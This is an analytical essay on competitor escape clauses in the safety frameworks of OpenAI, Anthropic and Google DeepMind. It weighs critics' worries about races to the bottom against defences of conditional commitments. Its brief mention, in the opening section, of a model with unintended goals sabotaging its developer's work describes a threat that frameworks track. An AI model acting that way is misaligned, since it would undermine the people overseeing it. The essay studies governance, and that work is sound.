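# Do Competitor Escape Clauses Hollow Out Voluntary AI Safety Commitments?

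## Safety frameworks and their clauses about competitors

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. These policies come from frontier developers, companies that train models among the most capable of the day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has its Frontier Safety Framework.

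These policies cover a few extreme dangers, not everyday faults such as wrong answers. OpenAI tracks its models' ability to help make biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. It counts a harm as "severe" if thousands of people die or are badly injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's list overlaps with OpenAI's and includes the risk that a model with unintended goals could sabotage the company's work.

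Some frameworks also contain competitor-conditional clauses, which make what a developer will do depend on what its rivals do. A loosening clause lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones. A tightening clause binds a developer to stricter conduct, but only if its rivals are behind it or are also careful. OpenAI added a loosening clause to its framework in April 2025. Anthropic had one from the start, broadened it in 2024, and rebuilt its policy around tightening clauses in February 2026.

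### If this capability, then these safeguards

The core of a safety framework is a conditional promise. The developer names in advance a level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, and promises that if a model reaches it, the developer will have certain safeguards in place before going further. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from the model, such as misuse filters, monitoring, and protection of the model against theft.

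In the biological and chemical category of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice with only a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry a biological threat through the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would be enough for a Critical model, so it promised to halt further development at that level until it had.

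OpenAI's staff first run automated tests on the model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, uses that report to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report describes how the harm could occur, which protections guard against it and how well they work. The group then recommends whether to deploy the model, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outside experts may test the model or give opinions, but they do not make the decision.

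Anthropic opens version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, by calling it "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". "Voluntary" here largely means that the company picks the thresholds and safeguards, judges whether it has met its own standard, and can rewrite the whole document. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with a role in choosing the company's directors. Anthropic must publish each new version no later than the day it takes effect, but no outsider has to agree to it. The company has issued nine versions in under three years. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks, as Williams and Freund note, and Anthropic keeps a separate document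 for its legal duties.

Competitors matter to such a policy because of marginal risk, which is the risk one developer's model adds to the risk that other developers' models already create. Suppose a competitor has released an unprotected model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen. A second developer's filter then prevents less harm than it would if no other model had that ability, because some of the people it turns away can use the competitor's model instead. How much less is disputed. A loosening clause lets a developer act on this reasoning.

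Some thresholds in these frameworks compare a model with the technology of a fixed past year, so a competitor's careless release cannot bring a model back under them. OpenAI measures the help a model gives a novice against the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. A competitor's release can, however, change how a developer responds once its model crosses a threshold.

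### OpenAI's loosening clause

The clause is in the "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's April 2025 framework. OpenAI says another developer "might develop or release a system with High or Critical capability" without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's, which could raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred", it may adjust the level of safeguards it requires in that capability area.

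The first of four conditions is confirmation, which rules out acting on a forecast or a rumour. OpenAI must also assess that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and publicly acknowledge that it is making the change. Finally, it must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to validate that claim. OpenAI says this last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

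That final condition requires less of OpenAI when the rival's safeguards are weaker. If the rival has none, almost any safeguard would meet it. The main limit on OpenAI is then the condition about overall risk, which depends on OpenAI's own estimate of marginal risk.

OpenAI announced the revision the same day in a blog post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which makes the trigger seem narrower and the conditions looser than they are in the policy. In the post, the trigger is that a competitor "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". The policy also covers a rival that develops such a system without releasing it, so a model used only inside another company could in principle trigger the clause, though OpenAI would have difficulty confirming that. The post omits the policy's requirement to share information that would let others check OpenAI's claim to be more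 protective. It also refers to adjusting "our requirements" in general, whereas under the policy a rival's poorly safeguarded cyber model would not justify relaxing OpenAI's biological safeguards.

The clause covers Critical capability as well as High. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has set out adequate safeguards in writing. OpenAI did not explain in either text whether "adjusting" its safeguards could include lifting that halt.

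OpenAI's framework also takes competitors into account in routine decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI tells its Safety Advisory Group to weigh the model's capabilities, the harms that could follow, how well the safeguards work, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To assess that baseline, the group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, along with any public evidence of their safeguards. The four conditions in the marginal-risk section do not apply to this step. The group could therefore find safeguards sufficient partly because rivals had already raised the baseline, and OpenAI would not have to announce an adjustment, as the marginal-risk section requires, because formally it would not have made one. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, though it may redact or summarise it.

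This wording dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

### Anthropic's clauses before 2026

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, included a narrow exception. Williams and Freund quote it as saying that the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" building up its AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it. The exception applied only if AI would be helpful in the defence. Anthropic said it would act only in consultation with government authorities and would make its case publicly as far as it could. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards fell far short of this description.

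Version 2.0, released in October 2024, also covered ordinary competitors. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer were to "pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making a case to the US government for regulation.

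Anthropic loosened its exception substantially between 2023 and 2024. The 2023 version applied only if there was a bad actor and an approaching catastrophe, while the 2024 footnote needed only a company that was about to reach a threshold with less protection than Anthropic required of itself. The footnote was also easier to satisfy than the clause OpenAI wrote six months later, because a rival only had to be "on track" to reach the threshold and because Anthropic did not promise to remain more protective than that rival. The 2024 footnote also replaced the plan to consult governments before acting with a plan to lobby one.

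A reader could easily have missed the broadened footnote, because Anthropic's policy changelog leaves it out of the "most notable changes" of October 2024, which it lists under eleven headings, from the timing of tests to new internal reports. The same entry says the update maintains the company's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. On paper, though, the footnote qualified that commitment throughout. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the old policy's commitments were "conditional in principle". Karnofsky (2026), the Anthropic employee who led the later rewrite, makes the same point about the text in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but grants that it had been easy to read the policy as more binding.

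### The rewrite of February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic reorganised its policy around the distinction between what it would do alone and what it thought everyone should do. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains this as a response to a collective action problem, because the overall risk depends on many developers and one that stopped while others carried on might leave the world less safe.

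The new policy has a table with a row for each capability threshold. One column gives Anthropic's own plan, which it expects to carry out "regardless of what any other company does". Another gives "ambitious industry-wide recommendations", but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". How much this matters depends on how much the two columns differ, which varies by row.

For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's own commitment differs little from the industry-wide recommendation. The company promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, controls on who may bypass them, and measures against theft. It expects these protections to satisfy the industry-wide recommendation too, but offers no guarantee against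 attackers who keep adapting.

The two columns differ on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The company's plan is to apply the same ASL-3 protections to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and share policy recommendations with governments. Under the industry-wide column, developers would have to make a strong argument that even well-resourced teams would be unlikely to get dangerous help from the model or to steal it. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security at about Level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by state-level adversaries.

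Anthropic's own plan differs most from the recommendation for the industry at the threshold for automated research, where AI systems take over or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. The plan is largely a list of projects and practices: ambitious research into security, logs of all critical AI development work that AI tools search for trouble, systematic checks on Claude's behaviour, internal testers who are better at finding holes in the filters than the outside participants in its bug bounties, and published reports with outside review. The recommendation for the industry is about results. A developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including teams with the backing of leading states, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and show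 that the model is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on its own. Anthropic promises to work on the projects and practices in its plan, but whether it must meet the industry recommendation depends on its competitors.

Williams and Freund describe the effect as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of safeguards and could lower it if others did not match it. Now it starts from a lower level and raises it if others do the same, or if it has a clear lead. They add that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard; the change concerns what it will do about more capable models.

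### Appendix A and its three scenarios

The conditions for going up are in Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors". Two of its three scenarios depend on the term "highly capable", which describes a model that Anthropic concludes crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Under version 3.4, a model crosses that threshold if either the company's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has undergone a "dramatic acceleration" that probably comes from automating the research.

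Dramatic acceleration means progress at double the baseline rate, so that one year brings as much as two normally would. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the "effective" gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Because progress compounds, two such years bring a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain, which an accelerated year would have to match. Anthropic must observe or expect this doubling relative to both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

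Anthropic has revised the definition. In February the test was whether a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April the company clarified that it meant the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers, according to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). In July it added that the threshold is not met if AI tools are making progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is flat or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic presented these edits as clarifications of a concept that is hard to define, which seems fair, but they also change when its promises about competitors apply.

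The first scenario, "Anthropic in the lead", applies when Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop a highly capable model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The company then requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of the industry-wide recommendations, and will delay development and deployment as needed to get one. This is the closest the policy comes to a promise to pause. The commitment lasts only until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which is a lower bar than the clear evidence required for it to apply.

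The second scenario, "Competitors have strong safety measures", applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors who have developed or will soon develop a highly capable model can make strong arguments that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then meet or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, as best it can assess it, and again delay until it does. Because the condition covers all of these competitors, the commitment doesn't apply if even one of them lacks such an argument.

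Neither of these covers the situation in between, in which Anthropic has a highly capable model, at least one rival is close behind, and at least one of the rivals is careless. The appendix does not oblige Anthropic to delay anything in that situation. Its company plans still apply, and since April the text has included a statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases as well. Anthropic explained that it had always been free to do so. But being free to pause does not commit Anthropic to pausing, and people usually have this situation in mind when they talk about a race.

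The third scenario, "general upleveling", applies more broadly but commits Anthropic to less. A single competitor can trigger it, and the models need not be highly capable. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has put in place a measure significantly better than Anthropic's equivalent, and could match it at comparable or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to do so, but it will not necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

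Anthropic calls these commitments "necessarily high-level and limited" and concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. This became a practical question on 10 November 2026, when the company stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the automated-research threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, puts that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. The first scenario requires a highly capable model that exists or is imminent, but the filing gives no date for the future models.

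The rewritten policy still leaves Anthropic some room to cite competitors when justifying its own risks. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report explaining whether it thinks the risks of its models are justified. It may argue there that its own contribution is relatively small given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Even if no safeguard is weakened, this argument can support going ahead at a level of risk the company would otherwise find too high. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on this argument, the report must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what part the comparison played, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must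 explicitly approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide and inform both bodies afterwards.

### Google DeepMind's statement, and the clauses compared

Google DeepMind had made a similar distinction a year before Anthropic's rewrite. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, reasoning that they would benefit society much less if only some developers applied them. It also said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. This is the least specific of the clauses, because it does not specify how many organisations would have to go without similar protocols, or what Google DeepMind would then drop. OpenAI named a trigger and four conditions, and Anthropic in 2024 at least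 named a threshold that the rival had to be approaching. Google DeepMind's statement counts as a loosening clause because the framework sets out the protocols and then makes their adoption uncertain, but it is closer to a general reservation than to a rule.

In each of these clauses, the developer itself judges whether the condition is met. Where the condition depends on a rival's safeguards, the developer also decides whether they are comparable to its own. The table includes Anthropic's two earlier clauses, which are no longer in force, because they come up in later arguments about the policy.

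| Clause | Trigger | Who judges | What may change | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loosening** | | | | |
| OpenAI, marginal-risk section (April 2025) | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Safeguards in that capability area may come down, but must stay above the rival's | The fact of the adjustment, and information showing that its safeguards are still more protective |
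| OpenAI, baseline risk (April 2025) | Rivals have deployed models past the same thresholds | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, then its leadership | Which safeguards count as sufficient | No specific notice; general reasoning for major deployments |
| Anthropic, emergency exception (2023, replaced) | A reckless bad actor makes global catastrophe imminent | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | Restrictions on its own scaling | Its case for acting, as far as possible |
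| Anthropic, footnote (October 2024, replaced) | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | Required safeguards may come down | The overall level of risk, its own models included |
| Anthropic, marginal risk analysis (version 3.4) | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic's share is relatively small | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if the argument plays a major role | It may go ahead despite high overall risk | Comparison with rivals, its role in the decision, benefits, and advocacy efforts |
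| Google DeepMind, statement on adoption (February 2025) | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | Google DeepMind | Adoption of the framework's protocols | Nothing in the statement itself |
| **Tightening** | | | | |
| Anthropic in the lead (version 3.4) | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clearly no rival soon will | Anthropic | It must have a strong argument that risk is contained, and delay until it does or the lead is gone | Nothing specific in the appendix; regular Risk Reports |
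| Competitors have strong safety measures (version 3.4) | All rivals with highly capable models, present or soon to come, can show that risk is contained | Anthropic | It must match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay until it does | Nothing specific in the appendix; regular Risk Reports |
| General upleveling (version 3.4) | One rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Anthropic | It must make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Nothing specific in the appendix; regular Risk Reports |

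## The case that the clauses hollow out the commitments

OpenAI published its loosening clause on 15 April 2025, and critics objected within a day. Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected their reactions in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a news report for *Fortune*. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival, told them that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that nothing it says about safety is "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure really governs its decisions.

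In the remarks Goldman and Kahn printed, neither man discussed the four conditions OpenAI had attached to the clause. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but he was objecting to its decision to stop requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models retrained for a particular use), not to the clause. He was "overall happy" to see the framework updated.

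The more detailed case comes from longer pieces, mainly by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and researchers at GovAI, and from public arguments that Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had with Anthropic's staff. Their combined argument is that a clause of this kind frees a developer from its promise once keeping it becomes a burden. The least careful rival triggers the clause, and the developer decides for itself whether that has happened.

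### A promise that lapses when it gets expensive

A safety framework changes what a developer does only if it requires something the developer would not have done anyway, such as delaying a launch or spending months on security work. Much of the burden of these steps comes from competition. A developer with no close rival loses three months of sales if it delays a model by three months, but one with a rival a few weeks behind may lose its customers for good. The commercial and strategic disadvantage of slowing down while rivals continue is called racing pressure. Critics argue that a commitment that lapses because of what rivals do will lapse just when it would have started to constrain the developer.

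Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes several people who made this point after Anthropic's February rewrite. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, told an Anthropic employee that the whole point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when circumstances are unfavourable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, said that every AI company he could recall promising to do an expensive safe thing later had reneged "as soon as the bill comes due". His one exception was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with an ethics board, though he said Google did not keep its side of the deal.

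The journalist Garrison Lovely, also quoted by Mowshowitz, made a version of the argument that doesn't assume bad faith. Lovely wrote that once a company has decided the race is better with it taking part, "you can never decide not to race". Anthropic's stated reason for not promising to pause alone is that less careful developers would then set the pace. That reason applies whenever a less careful developer is close behind, and it may get stronger as models become more dangerous, because leaving the lead to someone careless then looks worse.

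OpenAI's defenders can reply that a rival's missing safeguards trigger its clause, not the difficulty of keeping the promise. If a rival is fast but just as careful, OpenAI faces plenty of pressure to race, but the clause doesn't release it from its commitment. This answers part of the objection, and critics are wrong to treat all competition alike. But when a rival gains speed by skipping safeguards, OpenAI has both a motive to loosen its commitment and permission to do so.

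The reply is weaker for Anthropic, which cites competition openly. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said the company did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's policy also distinguishes careful competitors from careless ones, since it binds the company more tightly if all its closest rivals are careful, but it starts from the assumption that some will be careless.

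### Any one rival is enough

OpenAI's clause refers to "another" developer, so one careless company can meet the condition even if every other company behaves well. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), says that measuring risk against competitors lets the least responsible one set the baseline for the industry.

The more rivals a developer has, the more likely it is that at least one will trigger a loosening clause. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has six rivals, and each independently has a 20% chance in any given year of releasing a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The chance that all six stay careful for the year is 0.8^6, or about 26%, so the chance that at least one is careless is about 74%. A clause that loosens commitments when any one rival is careless could therefore be triggered in roughly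 three years out of four, while a clause that tightens them only when all six are careful would apply in about one year out of four.

| Rivals that count | At least one is careless (loosening clause triggered) | All are careful (tightening clause applies) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 36% | 64% |
| 6 | 74% | 26% |
| 12 | 93% | 7% |

Each rival in this example is careful four years out of five, yet in most years at least one of the six is careless and triggers the clause. To keep the chance of a trigger below 10% a year, each rival would have to be careless in fewer than about 1.7% of years. If the years are also independent of one another, the chance of at least one trigger over three years is about 98%.

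Independence is a generous assumption, because developers watch each other, hire from the same pool and answer to many of the same governments. If the six always behaved alike, the chance of a trigger would fall to 20% and the chance that all were careful would rise to 80%. Under a milder correlation, if half of all years were lax, with a 35% chance of carelessness for each rival, and half were strict, with a 5% chance, the average would still be 20%, but the chance of at least one careless rival would be about 59%. Correlation makes the trigger rarer, but it also means that more rivals tend to be careless in the same year. Rivals could also diverge, for instance if one company courted the customers that stricter companies turned away, which would push the chance of a trigger above 74%.

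The chance that OpenAI would actually lower its safeguards is below 74%, because the clause sets other conditions. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. If it could confirm only half of such cases, the 74% would fall to 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%. The condition about overall risk could then rule out lowering safeguards in some of the remaining cases. These conditions answer the claim that any careless release frees OpenAI to do as it likes, but the least careful company still starts the process.

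The need for evidence has the opposite effect on Anthropic's tightening clauses. OpenAI's safeguards stay where they are when it is unsure about a rival, whereas Anthropic's stricter requirement applies only if it has "strong evidence" about every relevant competitor. Anthropic counts only competitors that have a highly capable model or soon will, so the number may well be two rather than six. With two rivals that are each careful 80% of the time, the condition holds 64% of the time. If Anthropic can get strong evidence about a careful rival only half the time, that falls to (0.8 × 0.5)^2, or 16%, and with six rivals to under half of one per cent. Anthropic says it will use its best judgment where information is missing, which could make the condition easier to meet in practice.

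Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's new standard as a promise to be "as responsible as the least responsible major rival". This fairly describes what decides whether the stricter requirement applies, but it is misleading about how Anthropic would behave if the requirement didn't apply. Anthropic's own plan applies whatever its rivals do, and nothing in the policy requires it to copy the worst competitor. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to do much better than that standard, but he objects that the policy doesn't require it to, so he has to rely on its leaders' choices.

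### The developer that gains is also the judge

A developer invokes a clause by declaring that its condition has been met and changing its conduct as a result. Williams and colleagues divide the judgement this requires into three parts. The developer has to establish that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

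Judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is hard even for the company that built it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stronger ASL-3 protections as a precaution because it had not settled whether the model needed them. A developer knows far less about a competitor's model, and may have to rely on model cards and press releases that use different tests or exaggerate performance. If it overrates the model's abilities, it may wrongly conclude that the model has crossed a threshold.

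The second part is prone to error in the same direction. Companies keep some safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons, and outsiders can't learn everything a developer did before release by questioning the finished model. Two companies may also get equally good protection from different methods, so a developer looking for a rival's safeguards will tend to miss some. Williams and colleagues add that bias can lead companies to overrate their own protections and underrate those of others, and that competitive pressure makes this worse. The likely mistakes therefore all favour lowering safeguards, which would also be profitable for the company.

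In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz (2025) worries that OpenAI could easily use the clause as an excuse, especially when the careless rival is well behind. A weaker model with poor safeguards may be less dangerous than a stronger model with somewhat better ones. Even Williams and Freund, who on balance support Anthropic's rewrite, thought using the company's old escape clause would have created a "perverse incentive" to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't.

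To address this, OpenAI promises to acknowledge any adjustment publicly and to share information showing that it is still more protective than the rival. Mowshowitz likes the first promise because OpenAI would be accusing another laboratory of acting irresponsibly, which gives everyone a reason to avoid being accused. He would also have OpenAI name the rival and explain what that rival did. He wants a trusted third party to check that OpenAI's model is no more capable than the rival's and that its protections include everything the rival has and more.

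OpenAI's conditions partly answer the objection. A rival knows its own safeguards and has every reason to correct a false claim about them, and companies have sometimes evaluated each other's models, as Williams and colleagues note. OpenAI therefore could not easily bluff about a rival's safeguards for long. But it has to share information only to support its claim that its own safeguards are more protective, not its judgement that an adjustment would not meaningfully raise overall risk. The case for an adjustment depends mostly on that judgement, which is also harder to make. OpenAI can also act without any outsider's agreement.

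### A floor measured from the lowest standard

OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival, but that standard drops if the rival weakens its safeguards. This matters more if several developers have similar clauses, because each reduction in safeguards can become a reason for another developer to reduce its own.

Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. Google DeepMind had dropped its sentence about adopting protocols only if others did, but kept a passage under which it may adjust security levels if a model is no more capable than publicly available ones with weaker security. Under Meta's definition, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally,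 this could mean that neither of two equally dangerous models reaches the threshold, because the scenario would still be possible if either one disappeared. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition. Microsoft and Amazon refer more loosely to the help a model gives beyond existing tools.

Suppose three developers block 95%, 90% and 85% of dangerous requests, and a fourth blocks only 40%. If the first three have clauses like OpenAI's, each could reduce its safeguards to just above 40% and still be more protective than the fourth. They might do so one at a time. The developer at 95% might drop to 60% first. The other two might have ignored one careless company, but they have more reason to follow once a leading competitor is also at 60%. If everyone measures accurately, the decline stops just above 40%, because none of the three may go below the rival it is responding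 to.

Bad measurement can remove even that limit. Suppose two developers both block 80%, but each underestimates the other by 15 points because it can see all of its own protections and only some of its rival's. Suppose also that each regards a 15-point gap as a lack of comparable safeguards. The first developer thinks the second is at 65%, so it reduces its own protection to 70%. The second now thinks the first is at 55% and goes down to 60%. After one more round they are at 50% and 40%. Neither was careless at the start, and each believed after every cut that it was still the more careful of the two. Mowshowitz warns of this sort of case, in which two laboratories could each claim that the other is the reckless one.

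Small increases in risk can also add up. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, in which each company correctly judges that its own contribution is minor, but nobody tracks the total. If six developers each raised the overall risk by 3%, it would rise by 19%, and after four such rounds it would have doubled. OpenAI forbids a "meaningful" increase, but a series of increases, each too small to be meaningful, could pass that test if OpenAI compared each one only with the risk just before it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by the developers, has also warned of "risk creep".

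Relative standards aren't always lax. Williams and colleagues cite, as a normal use of marginal risk, a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be, taken as a whole, at least as good as what already exists. The benchmark is the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. A loosening clause makes roughly the same comparison as that airline.

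Some of OpenAI's critics give it credit for this last condition, which responds to the fear of a race to the bottom. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, describes the marginal-risk section as good, though he calls OpenAI "very untrustworthy" on safety. He doubts that OpenAI would stay more protective than its rival, but he thinks a public promise to do so and to share the evidence is better than none. He also thinks the section could make it easier for OpenAI to admit when its safeguards are inadequate.

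The condition does keep OpenAI's safeguards from falling below a rival's, provided OpenAI has measured the rival's correctly. If every developer shared enough information for the others to see what it was doing, the misjudgement in the second example would also disappear. But only the condition about overall risk could keep OpenAI's safeguards near their original level.

This objection applies less to Anthropic's current tightening clauses, which compare the company with careful competitors and so push its standards up. Williams and Freund worry instead that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might now cite its rewrite as a reason to weaken their own promises, without adding the public reporting that Anthropic introduced alongside it.

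### Whether there was a commitment to hollow out

Some critics think the clauses are a secondary problem because the frameworks never bound anyone. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined OpenAI's policy with a method from the study of design that distinguishes what an object makes people do from what it merely lets them do. They sorted passages by strength, from "allows" through "encourages" and "requests" to "demands" or "refuses". They found no demands and only one refusal, which prevents the Safety Advisory Group from blocking a decision by OpenAI's leadership.

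Their third finding is that the framework allows OpenAI's chief executive to deploy models with dangerous capabilities, "especially if" other developers do so. Coggins and colleagues also observe that OpenAI treats competitors' behavior only as a reason to tolerate more risk. Nothing in the marginal-risk section would make OpenAI raise its own standard if a rival were unusually careful.

The claim in the paper's title holds up, but it proves less about the clause than it seems to. One reason the paper gives for finding that the framework demands nothing is that it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that test, no voluntary policy could demand anything, with or without a competitor-conditional clause. The paper is also inconsistent about the clause, which it says "allows" riskier deployment in one place and "encourages" it in another, although these are different grades on its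 own scale. It covers only one framework, so it has no comparison with a policy that lacks such a clause.

Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion from the governance provisions. Because OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions on both deployments and the framework itself, he writes, the document "does not commit OpenAI to anything". He credits the company for being clear about that. Stein-Perlman also thinks the framework is too weak to constrain OpenAI, with or without the clause.

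If they are right, "hollowing out" is the wrong description, at least for OpenAI, because a chief executive who can overrule the safety staff does not need an escape clause. The clause still affects what outsiders can say afterwards, because it lets a company lower its safeguards and truthfully say that it followed its policy. Without the clause, the company would have to break the policy or rewrite it in public, and either would attract attention. Losing that attention matters less than the critics' slogans suggest, but it does matter if embarrassment is the main thing holding a company to its word.

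The dispute over Anthropic's rewrite also centres on this. Mowshowitz says that from then on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". Habryka argues that Anthropic should say "intending" instead of "committed", because its staff now explain at length why nobody should hold the company to its old promises. Karnofsky's point that the old text was always conditional weakens the charge that Anthropic changed the rules without warning. But Mowshowitz sees a large difference between the two versions. The 2024 footnote applied only if a rival was at or near a threshold and Anthropic's own added risk was small. The new policy lets Anthropic cross a threshold first, even if the added risk is not small.

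Neither Habryka nor Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to keep the old promise. Habryka calls it "obviously unworkable" and says Anthropic should never have published it. Mowshowitz thinks admitting the change early was better than quietly breaking the promise later. But both argue that a company that breaks its word should face a penalty, even when breaking it is the right decision. Public anger was the only penalty the old policy had, and Mowshowitz objects when Karnofsky treats that anger as a further reason to stop making hard commitments. A company that says in advance that it is only stating its intentions has little to be ashamed of when they change.

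Anthropic has said it would consider pausing in other cases too. That doesn't satisfy critics who want an obligation, but the company could still prove them wrong by its actions. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to use its rivals' conduct as an almost universal excuse for going ahead whenever stopping would be expensive. He has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself.

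## The case that an honest condition is more credible

Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, agrees with the critics about what changed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he calls the move away from implied promises to pause unilaterally the biggest change in the new policy, and he wishes the original had not implied them so strongly. But unlike the critics, he thinks the old promise was doing little good and some harm, and that Anthropic will reduce risk more by separating what it can do alone from what it can't.

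Most of the defence of escape clauses comes from Anthropic's leaders and staff, who have an obvious interest in it but also know what it was like to work under the old policy. OpenAI has said very little to defend its own clause, which it announced under the heading "Responding to shifts in the frontier landscape", listing the conditions without explaining why it needed the clause. Its framework gives one reason, which concerns marginal risk. OpenAI did not argue that stopping would reduce its influence or that fixed thresholds distort testing.

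### Escape clauses in the first proposals

The idea of an escape clause is as old as safety frameworks. Karnofsky worked out the basic scheme in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In its introductory post, METR raised the worry that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones went as fast as they could. It suggested that developers write an exception into their policies. A developer that used the exception would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe and that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate risk of catastrophe.

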